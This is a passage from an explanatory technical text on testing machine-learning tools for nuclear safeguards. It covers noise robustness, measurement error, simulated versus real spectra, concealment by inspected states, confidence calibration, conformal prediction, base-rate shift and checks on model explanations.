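The standard network is right 84 per cent of the time at the lowest noise level and 25 per cent at 0.25. Accuracy holds steady between 0.15 and 0.20 and then drops by more than half at the next step, so a tester who stopped at 0.20 would have reported that the model was mediocre but stable. Raising the noise until the model plainly fails is worthwhile, because the user needs to know where that happens.

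The alternative does better at six of the eight levels, worse at 0.20 and the same at 1.00. Oak Ridge regards this as a great improvement in robustness, which seems too strong. Every percentage in the table matches a whole number out of 32, which suggests that the laboratory tested only 32 spectrograms at each level. If so, the gain at 0.05 is one spectrogram, the loss at 0.20 is also one, and the largest gain, at 0.25, is five. Over all eight levels the alternative gets 114 out of 256 right and the standard network 101, which is encouraging, but the test is small. The 84 per cent is also uncertain, since 27 correct out of 32 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 67 to 95 per cent.

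An analyst would also need to know what a noise level of 0.25 corresponds to at a real station, but the paper doesn't tie its scale to any sensor. Random noise is easy to add, but much of what goes wrong in the field is not random. Steam hides part of the picture, a pump hums at one frequency, and dirt builds up on a lens over months. Realistic test noise therefore has to come from people who have serviced the equipment, or from recordings made while such problems were occurring. A useful brittleness figure would be something like "misses rise from 2 per cent to 11 per cent when steam covers a third of the pond, based on 90 cask movements".

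### Measurement error in nuclear accounting

At plants that handle nuclear material as powder, liquid or gas, inspectors can't count items, so they check the books. Over each period they calculate a material balance:

balance = opening inventory + material in − material out − closing inventory.

With perfect measurements and no losses, the balance would be zero. Measurement error scatters it around zero, so an inspector looks for a balance too large for that error to explain. At a plant handling 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent error would be 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as significant for making a bomb.

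Another way to look for losses is to train a neural network on past data to predict a process's output from its input, and to raise an alarm when the measured output differs too much from the prediction. *Impact of Safeguards Measurement Errors on Deep Neural Networks* (Shoman and Burr, 2021), a presentation from Sandia and Los Alamos, reported that such models degrade rapidly once the measurements contain error, and that traditional accounting degrades less.

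Their explanation starts from how instruments err. They write a measurement as

M = G × (1 + S + R),

where G is the true quantity, R is a random error that changes with every reading, and S is a systematic error that stays the same for a while, for instance until someone recalibrates the instrument. Within one measurement campaign S is constant, so only R spreads the readings. A neural network needs far more data than one campaign provides, so its developers pool many campaigns, each with its own S, and the pooled data spread more widely. If the two kinds of error are equally large, the standard deviation rises by a factor of about 1.4.

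A wider spread in the readings makes a loss harder to detect. Suppose the alarm is set to go off by mistake 5 per cent of the time, and a loss shifts the readings by three times the standard deviation of a single campaign. An inspector who works within that campaign will detect the loss about 91 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation is 1.4 times as large and the false alarm rate stays the same, detection falls to about 69 per cent. As the spread grows further, the chance of detection falls towards 5 per cent, where the alarm is no more likely to go off when there is a loss than when there isn't.

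Shoman and Burr conclude that the pooled model is "guaranteed" to do worse than traditional methods. They limit the claim to one design, a network that learns to predict normal output without any labelled examples of loss, and they give no detection rates for actual models, so the claim rests on their argument. The argument is good, but it does not rule out methods that estimate each campaign's systematic error separately or need less data. *The Power of Priors*, a later paper by Shoman and Honnold at Sandia, starts from the same weakness in unsupervised methods and looks for improvement at enrichment plants.

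A model trained and tested on data from a single campaign, or on simulated flows with no systematic error, will perform much better in testing than it will after the next recalibration. Testers should therefore use data from several campaigns and keep at least one entirely out of training.

### A perfect score on simulated spectra

Researchers at the University of Sharjah, in the United Arab Emirates, reported in 2026 that machine learning had sorted uranium into categories from simulated gamma spectra without error. Simulation is attractive here because real samples are scarce and closely guarded, while a computer can generate as many spectra as needed.

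The result shows that the categories differ clearly enough in the simulated spectra for a model to separate them. If the model had failed on these spectra, there would have been no reason to test it on real uranium. By the 3/n rule, a million error-free simulated trials would put the miss rate below three in a million, but only for material inside the simulation. They would not show how well the simulation matches a drum in a storage hall, with walls of uncertain thickness and other drums close by.

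Inspectors may also use a different detector from the one on which the model was tested. The Sharjah study simulated a high-purity germanium detector, which can distinguish gamma rays of very similar energy but has to be kept cold. The IAEA's new M400 works at room temperature but has coarser resolution, so lines that are separate in a germanium spectrum may blur together. The model's categories are also too broad to verify a declared figure, which is what an inspector usually has to do. Even a correct label of "low-enriched" would not confirm a declared enrichment of 4.5 per cent.

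An Oak Ridge paper, *Machine learning framework for predicting uranium enrichments*, comes closer to what the inspector needs. It concerns the M400 itself, and the team tested its model on measured spectra, with 99.35 and 98 per cent classified correctly. These figures are lower than Sharjah's but more useful, because they reflect at least some of the differences between a real detector and a simulated one. They still don't show how well the model would perform at a plant the team never measured.

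Measured data are sometimes almost impossible to get. *Developing a machine learning-based verification method for subcritical nuclear tests* (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes using gamma rays to check that a very small nuclear experiment stayed within the test ban, which no existing method can do. The model reached 97 per cent accuracy, but it was trained and tested only on simulated spectra, and the paper leaves its robustness to future work. Only a state that conducts such experiments could supply real spectra, so validation may have to wait for the kind of cooperation the method is meant to support.

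Where physical samples exist, they should be used to test the model. *Validation of a Machine Learning–Based Nuclear Forensics Methodology* makes this point about models that infer what kind of reactor produced a batch of plutonium, and describes a check on a newly made sample. One sample can't establish an error rate, since by the exact form of the 3/n rule a single success excludes only error rates above 95 per cent. But it can expose a serious mistake in the simulation, which no number of simulated samples would do.

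### When the inspected party is hiding something

The tests so far treat the conditions of use as random, but a cheating state will try to choose them. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe how governments adapt their strategy to the monitoring they face, hiding a programme when they think it will go undetected. Iraq hid its programme before 1991, and safeguards largely missed it. Allison and Herzog add that detecting nuclear sites automatically from thermal images remains difficult because states deliberately obscure the signs.

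Suppose a detector misses 2 per cent of casks in nine kinds of condition and 40 per cent in a tenth. If all ten are equally common, the average miss rate is just under 6 per cent, which is a fair summary when conditions arise by chance. But if an operator knows about the tenth condition and can bring it about, the miss rate is 40 per cent. The 3/n rule also fails here, because it assumes that future cases resemble the test cases, and the operator is working to make sure that they don't.

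Some developers include attempts at concealment in their training data. According to The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025), Chinese researchers trained a network to recognise warheads from patterns of neutrons, using millions of simulated components. Some contained weapons-grade uranium, and others were disguised with lead or low-enriched material. The researchers calculate that several rounds of randomised checks would reduce the odds of deception almost to zero. If a fake passes one round with probability q, it passes k independent rounds with probability q^k, which shrinks quickly as k grows. But the rounds may not be independent, because a fake that exploits a weakness in the model may pass every round unless the randomisation changes something the fake relies on.

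Developers also tend to think up disguises that their model can handle. A separate team that has no stake in the model's success and includes people who know how a plant runs is more likely to find disguises that the model misses. The report should present the results on that team's cases separately, because averaging them with routine cases would hide how the model did on them. The detailed results should stay confidential, since a list of the conditions in which a detector fails is most useful to the party being monitored.

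### Fixing the pass mark beforehand

The inspectorate should write down the pass mark before anyone sees the results, because people who have spent two years on a model can usually find a reason to accept a disappointing result. The pass mark should depend on the model's role. A model that only orders the queue can pass with a miss rate that would be too high for one that discards pictures. The pass mark should also state the false alarm rate at which the testers will count misses, since the model's threshold determines both rates. Anderson and colleagues describe a similar approach to competing goals, in which developers hold the secondary measures constant and compare models on the main one.

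The tester also needs to decide how many cases to use. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model misses fewer than 5 per cent of casks, the test must have 59 cases with no misses, 93 with at most one, or 124 with at most two. A good model with a true miss rate of 1 per cent would fail the 59-case test about 45 per cent of the time, but the 124-case test only about 13 per cent of the time. A tester cannot start with 59 cases and extend the test to 93 after seeing a miss, because the second chance to pass lowers the confidence below 95 per cent.

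Few inspectorates could find 124 independent cask movements at every plant within a reasonable time, and delay has drawbacks. Allison and Herzog list validation protocols among the reasons why promising detection software may go unused for years, while the tools that help a state to hide improve at a commercial pace. This objection carries weight if a model must stay switched off until it passes the test, but much less if the model is first used to order the review queue, because each cask the inspectors find then adds a case to the test.

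## Reading the model's confidence figures

A test with a pass mark gives an inspectorate one or two error rates for the whole model. Many tools also attach a confidence figure to each output, such as "cask, 90%". If the figures are calibrated, they are more useful than an overall rate because they let the analyst spend longer on the doubtful pictures.

The figure usually comes from the last step of the network, which computes a raw number z for each possible label. The softmax formula then turns these numbers into positive scores that add up to 1:

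score for label k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j), summed over all labels j.

The formula does not guarantee that labels scored 0.9 will be right nine times in ten, even though the scores look like probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that networks had become more accurate but less well calibrated. On one set of photographs, an old five-layer network's average score closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average score was well above its accuracy. The likely reason is that once a network labels almost all its training pictures correctly, training can still lower the penalty for error by pushing the scores closer to 1.

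### Comparing scores with results

To check the scores, testers take outputs whose true answers they know, group them by score, and compare each group's average score with the share that were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |share correct in group m − average score in group m|,

where n_m is the number of outputs in group m and n is the total. Here is an invented example, for a cask detector tested on 1,000 pictures.

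| Score | Pictures | Average score | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 500 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| | 1,000 | | | | ECE = 0.070 |

The detector is overconfident at every confidence level, most of all between 0.7 and 0.8. Guo and colleagues suggest that users in high-risk settings also check the largest gap between confidence and accuracy, here 0.15, because the average gap can be small even when one gap is large.

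When events are rare, a low average calibration error can hide large errors among the flagged outputs. In the earlier camera example, the higher threshold flagged about 2,000 of 100,000 images, and fewer than 1 per cent of the flags were real. Suppose the detector gave every flagged image a score of 0.9 for "undeclared movement" and had perfect scores on all the others. Its overall calibration error would be only about 0.018, because the flagged images are 2 per cent of the total. An inspectorate should therefore ask for the calibration error among the flagged outputs as well as the overall figure.

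The usefulness of a calibration test also depends on which scores the testers checked. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) distinguishes top-label calibration, which concerns only the score of the label the model chose, from class-wise calibration, which concerns the score of every label. An analyst worried about misses needs class-wise calibration, because they need to know how often a picture with a cask score of 0.05 actually contains a cask.

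Small differences in calibration error mean little. In a group of 100 outputs scored 0.9, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically show a gap of two or three percentage points between score and accuracy by chance alone. The measured error also depends on how the outputs are grouped. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026), an untreated model and one with corrected scores both had an error of 0.032 with ten groups, but with fifteen groups the corrected model had the higher error, at 0.042 against 0.035. Liu computed the error of several models in four ways and reported that all four ranked the models alike, but these figures don't quite support that.

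### Correcting the scores

The most common correction is *temperature scaling*, which divides all the raw numbers by a constant T before applying the softmax. If a picture has a raw number of 4 for "cask" and 1 for "no cask", the cask score without scaling is exp(4) / [exp(4) + exp(1)], or 0.95. With T = 2, the raw numbers become 2 and 0.5, and the score falls to 0.82. Developers choose the T that gives the true labels the highest combined probability on labelled data kept out of training. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) explains that the best T is typically above 1, because deep networks are commonly overconfident.

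Temperature scaling never changes which label gets the highest score, so it can't make the model more accurate. It also applies the same T to every prediction, so it can't correct a model that is overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others. Isotonic regression, which fits any rising step-shaped curve from old scores to new ones, can correct such a model, but it needs more labelled data.

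The developers need separate data to show that the correction worked. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) describes a tool for predicting antibiotic resistance. Its developers used the same test set to choose between corrected and uncorrected scores, based on calibration error, and to report that error. They call the result optimistic. This is another case of the leakage problem, at a stage where people seldom look for it.

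A model's confidence figures can be corrected even when its original developers have left. In *A Method for Producing Hierarchical and Statistically Calibrated Predictions*, Hagen, Jackson and colleagues (2024) calibrated existing models that use small patches of a microscope image to predict how a plant made a uranium ore concentrate. They then combined the patch predictions into one probability for the whole image or sample. Treaty verification is one possible use of the method. The combining step needs as much care as the calibration. If ten patches each favour one process with a score of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, treating them as independent gives combined odds of 4 to the tenth power, about a million to one. But patches from one image share lighting and preparation, so they may all be wrong for the same reason.

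### Asking several models

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained for the same task, whose scores the software averages. As Wu and colleagues explain, training starts from random settings and can end in different solutions, so two networks with the same design and data may give different scores to a new picture. Analysts can learn from the spread of scores as well as the average. If five networks all give "cask" a score of 0.6, the picture is probably ambiguous. Scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.15 have the same average but suggest that the training data give little guidance on the picture.

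A variant called *dropout* takes less computing and uses only one network. The software switches off a random selection of the network's units, runs the network, and repeats this many times to measure how much the answers vary.

Agreement between networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because networks trained on the same images may make the same mistakes. Wu and colleagues compared several methods for estimating uncertainty on simulated reactor data and obtained different uncertainty bands, so a narrow band may only reflect the choice of method. Even so, ensembles have performed well. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found that ensembles of three models were better calibrated than single models on both familiar and changed data.

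### Returning a set of answers, or none

Instead of one label with a score, a model can return a list of labels that contains the right one with a stated probability, its *coverage*. Conformal prediction does this for any model that gives scores. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the steps, here for 90 per cent coverage:

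1. Set aside some labelled examples that the model never trained on, say 500.
2. For each one, subtract the score of the true label from 1. A large result means that the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the 500 results from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.9 × 501, rounded up, which is the 451st. Call it q.
4. For a new picture, list every label with a score of at least 1 − q.

If q is 0.7, the list includes every label that scores 0.3 or more. A picture with scores of 0.50 for "crane", 0.35 for "cask" and 0.15 for "vehicle" gets the list "crane or cask". If the new pictures come from the same source as the 500, the list contains the true label at least 90 per cent of the time. This holds however bad the model is, but a bad model produces long lists.

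The guarantee is an average over all pictures, which makes it weak for rare events. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, work out how weak. If a share α of all lists may omit the true label, and all the omissions fall on the rare class, which makes up a share π of cases, then the guaranteed coverage of that class is only

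1 − α/π, or zero if α is larger than π.

If a model's lists of possible labels include the correct one in 90 per cent of all cases, and a rare class makes up 23 per cent of those cases, the lists are guaranteed to include the correct label for only 56 per cent of the rare class. For 20 undeclared movements in 100,000 images, the guarantee is zero, because the lists could omit the correct label for all 20 and overall coverage could still be 99.98 per cent.

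Developers can fix this by computing a separate q from examples of the rare class alone. By the rule Li and colleagues give, this takes at least nine examples for 90 per cent coverage, 19 for 95 per cent and 99 for 99 per cent. With fewer, the method has to put the rare label on every list, so a person has to check every picture. An inspectorate with ten real examples could set a 90 per cent threshold, but would have only one example left to test it.

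A model can also decline to answer, either when its best score is too low or when its list has more than one label. If the detector in the table declined whenever its best score was below 0.8, it would answer for 700 pictures and be right on 615 of them, or 88 per cent, up from 78 per cent. Abstention helps only if people look at the other 300, so an inspectorate should count those pictures as review work and make sure the software doesn't file them with the unflagged ones.

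### Three methods at the same calibration error

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built a language model for nuclear texts by training an existing one on scientific abstracts from the US Department of Energy. *NukeLM* (2021) suggests the model could help nonproliferation analysts by picking out papers on the nuclear fuel cycle for them to read. In *Statistical Methods for Nonproliferation and Counterproliferation*, a 2023 dissertation completed with the laboratory's help, Hollis used the model to sort abstracts into 60 subjects and compared three ways of estimating its uncertainty.

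*Belief matching* treats the 60 probabilities as uncertain and trains the network to estimate their spread. The *hierarchical* version also takes into account that some subjects, such as nuclear fuels and nuclear waste, are related. The third method is dropout. For each abstract, Hollis drew 200 sets of probabilities, noted the most probable subject in each set, and listed the fewest subjects that accounted for a chosen share of the draws, such as 95 per cent. Coverage is the share of abstracts whose list contained the right subject. Hollis tuned the methods to almost the same calibration error to make the other measures comparable.

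| | Belief matching | Hierarchical | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.129 | 0.132 | 0.131 |
| Accuracy | 68.3% | 67.3% | 68.7% |
| Coverage | 70.4% | 79.5% | 83.3% |
| Average subjects listed | 1.09 | 4.61 | 1.76 |
| Top three subjects from one family | 12% | 48% | 27% |
| Minutes for 200 draws | 2.5 | 1.5 | 217 |

The methods look similar in the first two rows, but they differ in coverage, list length and speed. Belief matching almost always lists a single subject, so its list is hardly more likely to be right than its first guess. Dropout has the best coverage with short lists, but it takes about 88 times as long as belief matching and 147 times as long as the hierarchical method, because each draw requires running the whole network again. The hierarchical method is the fastest and tends to suggest related subjects, which may be easier for an analyst to interpret, but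 it lists between four and five subjects and still omits the right one a fifth of the time.

Dropout looks best for processing a batch of papers overnight, and the hierarchical method looks best for a search tool whose user is waiting for results. Anderson and colleagues, who report this comparison, leave open whether users with a lot of material to get through could act on such detailed uncertainty estimates.

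Matching the methods at 0.13 also left some of them at settings nobody would choose. In Hollis's further results, belief matching had a calibration error of 0.056 with nearly the same coverage, 70.0 per cent. Another setting raised its coverage to 84.0 per cent, but also raised the calibration error to 0.541 and the average list length to more than ten subjects. Calibration error and coverage can evidently change independently, so a buyer should ask for both at the setting the analysts will use.

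These averages are not much help for arms control, the subject closest to verification, because the test set had only six abstracts on it, compared with 53 for most subjects. One wrong answer on arms control would change the accuracy for that subject by 17 percentage points.

### When the base rate changes

Testers often fill half a test set with positives, because real ones are rare and they need enough to measure anything. A score calibrated on such a set will be far too high in the field. Analysts can calculate the error using odds, which are the chance that something is so divided by the chance that it isn't. As with the camera flags, the odds after seeing the output are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a positive receives that score than a negative does. On the test set, the odds before were 1 to 1, and a calibrated score of 0.9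 means odds of 9 to 1 afterwards, so the likelihood ratio is 9. In the field, where one case in 1,000 is positive, the odds before are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 999, or 1 to 111, which is a probability of 1/112. That is about 0.9 per cent, roughly a hundredth of the 90 per cent shown on the screen.

| Calibrated score on a half-positive test set | If 1 case in 1,000 is positive | If 1 case in 100,000 is positive |
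|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.999 | 50% | 1% |

Small differences at the top of the confidence scale now matter a great deal. They are also hard to verify, because telling a true 0.99 from a true 0.999 takes hundreds of test outputs in that range.

The same correction works for any two base rates. The software multiplies the odds of the score by the base-rate odds in the field and divides by the base-rate odds in the test set. *ARMD-Predict* offers this correction to hospitals, whose staff can enter their local rate of resistance. The correction leaves the order of the cases unchanged, so it doesn't help the model find anything. It can make the results worse if nobody adjusts the threshold. A tool that corrects its scores for a base rate of one in 1,000 but still flags only those above 0.5 won't flag any picture that originally scored below 0.999.

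Li and colleagues saw something similar with a model that predicted death within two years among lung cancer patients. They tried it in a hospital group with a lower death rate than the model's original data, and adjusted the scores to match. The share of patients sent for human review fell from 100 to 42.5 per cent, while overall coverage barely changed, from 91.7 to 91.0 per cent. A manager would probably watch these two figures, and both looked fine, but the model now cleared, without review, 39 per cent of the patients who went on to die. A separate threshold for deaths cut that to 1.7 per cent by sending almost everyone back to review. The figures are rough because they come from only 123 patients and 28 deaths, and the same adjustment made almost no difference to a second model.

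The user also has to know both base rates. The test set's base rate should be in the model's documentation, and *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) stresses that the correction is impossible without it. The base rate in the field is harder to determine. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) belongs to a line of research that estimates it from the model's own outputs on the new data. That could work for declared casks, which are common, but not for undeclared movements, because an error of 0.1 percentage points in the false alarm rate adds or removes 100 flags per 100,000 images, and the example had 20 real cases. Giving the analyst the likelihood ratio, or the corrected probability at several assumed base rates, would be more honest than giving a single percentage that depends on a guess.

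### When the pictures change too

The correction assumes that only the proportions have changed. Casks and harmless pictures must look as they did in the test, so that each score is as common within each group as it was then. This assumption fails if the model is brittle. Suppose that in clear air 9 per cent of cask pictures and 1 per cent of the others score about 0.9, which gives the likelihood ratio of 9. If steam changes both figures to 4 per cent, the ratio is 1 and the score carries no information. The correction will still give 0.9 per cent, although the true probability is 0.1 per cent.

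Liu found a case where developers break the assumption behind the base-rate correction. Many developers make up for a shortage of rare examples by adding artificial ones that blend two real ones. When Liu trained models on data balanced this way and applied the base-rate correction, the calibration error rose from 0.090 to 0.096. A correction fitted to real labelled data reduced it to 0.026. Liu hypothesizes that blending changes what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is. The experiments used tables of data, not images, but the warning applies to verification, where developers short of real violations have a strong reason to add artificial ones.

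Roschewitz and colleagues give the broadest evidence on images. They trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on real changes in the data, including new locations, scanners and patient groups. Models that started from large general image models were better calibrated throughout. Adding unrelated pictures of textures, about a tenth as many as the calibration pictures, made the corrected scores of single models more reliable on changed data but often harmed ensembles. Methods that helped on changed data often made calibration worse on the original data. An inspectorate may therefore have to accept slightly worse confidence figures at familiar plants to get better ones at unfamiliar plants.

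Conformal lists can fail just as badly. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports on kidney disease models whose lists were meant to contain the right answer 90 per cent of the time. Coverage was 97 per cent on familiar data but 22 to 25 per cent on patients from another source. For nearly all the new patients, two of the models gave lists with only one answer, which looked decisive but was wrong about three times in four. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a model can keep overall coverage at 90 per cent by covering all the familiar cases and failing on the unfamiliar ones.

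Software can detect that the data have changed, but it may not show how much less reliable the confidence figures have become. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested three standard detectors on eight tasks. The detectors raised an alarm on all eight, but the strength of the alarm had almost no relation to how far coverage had fallen. To measure that fall, someone has to label a sample of the new cases and compare the scores with the results again. Until inspectors have done this at a new plant, or after a change at an old one, a high confidence figure does not justify skipping a picture.

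## Checking the model's reasons when they are hard to see

A confidence figure doesn't show an inspector why the model chose its label. Suppose the operator of a fuel pond always switches on work lamps before moving a cask. A detector trained on that pond's pictures could learn to respond to the lamps. It would still find nearly every cask in testing, even on next year's pictures, and then miss the first cask the operator moved with the lamps off. An inspector who doesn't know what the model responds to can't distinguish this detector from one that recognises casks, and can't predict when it will fail.

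Networks pick up such shortcuts easily. *Report on Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection Workshop* (Borders, Glenski and colleagues, 2021) describes work by Thomas Grimes on networks that use a building's electrical signals to tell whether a pump is running. Other equipment gives each building its own background pattern in the signals, so a network can learn to recognise the building instead of the pump. In one trial, the background alone predicted the right answer about 80 per cent of the time. Grimes then changed the training to penalise features that reveal the background, which reduced that figure to chance. In the pump experiment, networks trained this way made 25 per cent fewer errors.

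### How the main methods work

A *saliency map* colours each part of an input according to its influence on the model's output. In the simplest version, the software calculates how much the output score would change if each pixel were slightly brighter. The map can mislead when the score has levelled off. For example, a score might rise steadily with one pixel's brightness, reach 1 at half brightness and then stay there. At full brightness, a small change has no effect, so the map shows the pixel as having no influence, although it produced the whole score.

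*Integrated gradients*, a method used in *Improving Robustness of Spectrogram Classifiers with Neural Stochastic Differential Equations* (2024), avoids this by starting from a blank input and adding up the effects on the way to the real one:

influence of pixel i = (x_i − b_i) × (1/m) × Σ ∂F/∂x_i, summed over m equal steps from b to x.

Here x is the real input, b is the blank input and F is the score. In the example, the slope is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 1, so the pixel gets credit for the whole score. But the result depends on which blank input is used. If that input is black, x_i − b_i is zero for every black pixel, so a dark cask can disappear from the map.

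*Grad-CAM* produces a coarser map from one of the network's late layers. Each filter in that layer gives a grid of responses, and the software adds the grids together, weighted by how strongly each filter affects the chosen label's score. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that when a network averages each grid before computing the score, the map only divides that score among the parts of the picture, so it is not independent evidence that the label is right.

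Saliency maps can expose some shortcuts. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a test in which a small white square appeared in the top-left corner of every training picture of a car and in no other training pictures. On new pictures with the square, the simple saliency map peaked in that corner 96 per cent of the time and Grad-CAM 100 per cent. On pictures without it, they peaked there 56 and 92 per cent of the time. This was an easy case, because the shortcut had a fixed place and the tester knew where to look. If the shortcut were lighting that brightened a whole hall, the map would show no such spot.

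Testers can also alter the input and check whether the output changes. If someone edits the cask out of a picture and the cask score stays at 0.95, the model is using something else. *SHAP* (Shapley additive explanations) does this systematically by averaging each feature's effect across combinations of the other features. Suppose a model scores gamma spectra for signs of an isotope. The score is 0.1 with neither of two peaks, 0.5 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second and 0.9 with both. Adding the first peak raises the score by 0.4 when the second is absent and by 0.6 when it is present, so its average effect is 0.5. The second peak's average effect is 0.3, and the two effects add up to the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

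*Peak-Based Nuclide Identification in HPGe γ-Spectrometry with Machine Learning and SHAP* (2026) applies the method to peaks that expert analysts had reviewed, so an analyst can compare the influential peaks with those that physics predicts. *SINAPSE* (2026) reports a similar check on a network that separates neutron pulses from gamma-ray pulses. The SHAP values were largest in the tail of the pulse, between 25 and 75 nanoseconds, which fits the physical difference between the two. Physicists knew of that difference independently of the SHAP values, so the network could have failed the check. Altering inputs can mislead, because a picture with a grey patch over the cask may resemble nothing in the training data, and the score may change for that reason alone.

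Another method is to show the analyst similar cases with known answers. For a flagged picture of the pond, the software might retrieve the five training pictures whose features inside the network are closest. If all five show lit lamps and only two show a cask, the inspector has good reason to doubt the flag. But the software measures similarity using the network's features, so a detail that the network ignores won't affect which pictures are retrieved.

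Developers can avoid much of the difficulty by using a model simple enough to read. *Classification of Nuclear Reactor Operations Using Spatial Importance and Multisensor Networks* (2022) compared a hidden Markov model with a neural network for classifying the operating state of a research reactor at Oak Ridge. A hidden Markov model consists largely of tables that give the probability of the reactor passing from one state to another and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. An engineer can check the tables for transitions that the reactor could never make.

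A readable output can help in the same way. Borders and colleagues describe how Dave Osthus of Los Alamos reconstructed the path of a radioactive source on a vehicle from a few radiation detectors. In a simulation, three models all fitted the readings well. The first had the source jumping erratically around the site. The second added a speed limit, but the source still wandered. Only the third, which also kept the source on the roads, gave a realistic path. The fit to the readings did not show what was wrong with the first two models, but anyone who looked at the paths could see it.

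### The "curtains" case

One way to test a model's reasons is to compare them with expert knowledge, as Oak Ridge did in the spectrogram work whose noise results appear above. The researchers sent 16 classes of electrical signal, including sine, square and triangle waves, through a building's wiring, recorded them at six places and turned the recordings into 10,000 spectrograms. Particular frequencies should identify each signal, so experts expected a good model's explanation to show mainly vertical stripes. According to Anderson and colleagues, the team used this expectation to judge whether a network had learned the right features during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general image network to a new task.

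The base network sometimes produced the stripes too, before fine-tuning. It had been trained only on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, and had no label for any electrical signal. The striped explanations belonged to predictions of the class "curtains", presumably because the vertical bands of a spectrogram resemble the folds of a curtain.

The maps may well have been accurate, since a network that labels a spectrogram as curtains probably does respond to the stripes. But a saliency map shows only which parts of the input influenced the output, not how the network interpreted them. *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* gives another example, a mammogram on which the model's map overlapped the cancer but the model scored the case at only 0.087. A reader who saw the map without the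 score would have thought that the model had detected the cancer.

Agreement with experts is weaker evidence that a model is sound if unsound models often agree too. Suppose 90 per cent of sound models produce stripes, but so do 60 per cent of unsound ones, because stripes are the most obvious feature of any spectrogram. Seeing stripes then multiplies the odds that a model is sound by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, while seeing none multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. These percentages are invented, and Anderson and colleagues say only that the "curtains" explanations occurred occasionally. Still, the test is probably better at rejecting models than at approving them.

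Explanations that don't match known patterns in the data can be a good reason to reject a model. *Neural SDEs for Robust and Explainable Analysis of Electromagnetic Unintended Radiated Emissions* reports that explanations from standard image networks did not reflect the regular repetition in the data, and that the same networks became almost useless under moderate noise. However, a model is not always wrong when its explanations disagree with expert knowledge, because it may have detected a real signature that the experts didn't know about.

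Testers can make agreement more informative by producing the same maps for the untuned network. If those maps show stripes as often as the tuned network's maps, the stripes are not evidence that the tuning worked. Chapagai and colleagues ran a stricter control by replacing the trained weights of a network's final layer with random ones. The maps changed almost completely, so they depended on what the network had learned. The rest of that study shows that a map can pass this control without indicating whether the network's answer is right.

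### Explanation or validation

The American nonproliferation laboratories made explanation a research priority and held a workshop on it in September 2020, with over 170 participants. Borders and colleagues report one takeaway, that the end use should drive the choice of method and that researchers must work closely with a system's future users. *Explainable AI* (2021), a feature by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, gives the main argument for requiring explanations. Data on weapons programmes are sparse, so a model's training has gaps. Mark Greaves, a scientist at the laboratory, argues that a system must at least explain its conclusions so that people can check them and use their own expertise to correct for those gaps.

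This argument starts from a real limit on testing. By the 3/n rule, a model that makes no errors on ten real cases could still have a miss rate of more than a quarter, and an expert in plutonium processing knows things that ten cases can't cover. But the argument assumes that explanations make a model's errors visible, and researchers can test that assumption only where they know the true answers.

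Chapagai and colleagues did so with chest X-rays. They trained two networks on images from an American hospital, then tested them at that hospital, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi, with more than 300,000 decisions for each network. For every decision, they measured how concentrated the saliency map was on the chest, where a plausible explanation should fall, and compared this with the model's margin, the distance between its score and the threshold. The table shows how well each measure separated right flags from wrong ones for the convolutional network. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen right flag ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

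| Test site | Share of flags that were wrong | Map on the chest | Model's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 64% | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 47% | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 57% | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The map was useless at the first two sites and somewhat informative in Hanoi, where the margin still did better. Combining the two did not help. At the training hospital, more concentrated maps went with slightly more errors after the researchers accounted for confidence. They built that relation into a combined error detector, but the relation was reversed in Hanoi, so the map made the detector worse there. For the second network, a transformer, the maps added almost nothing at any site.

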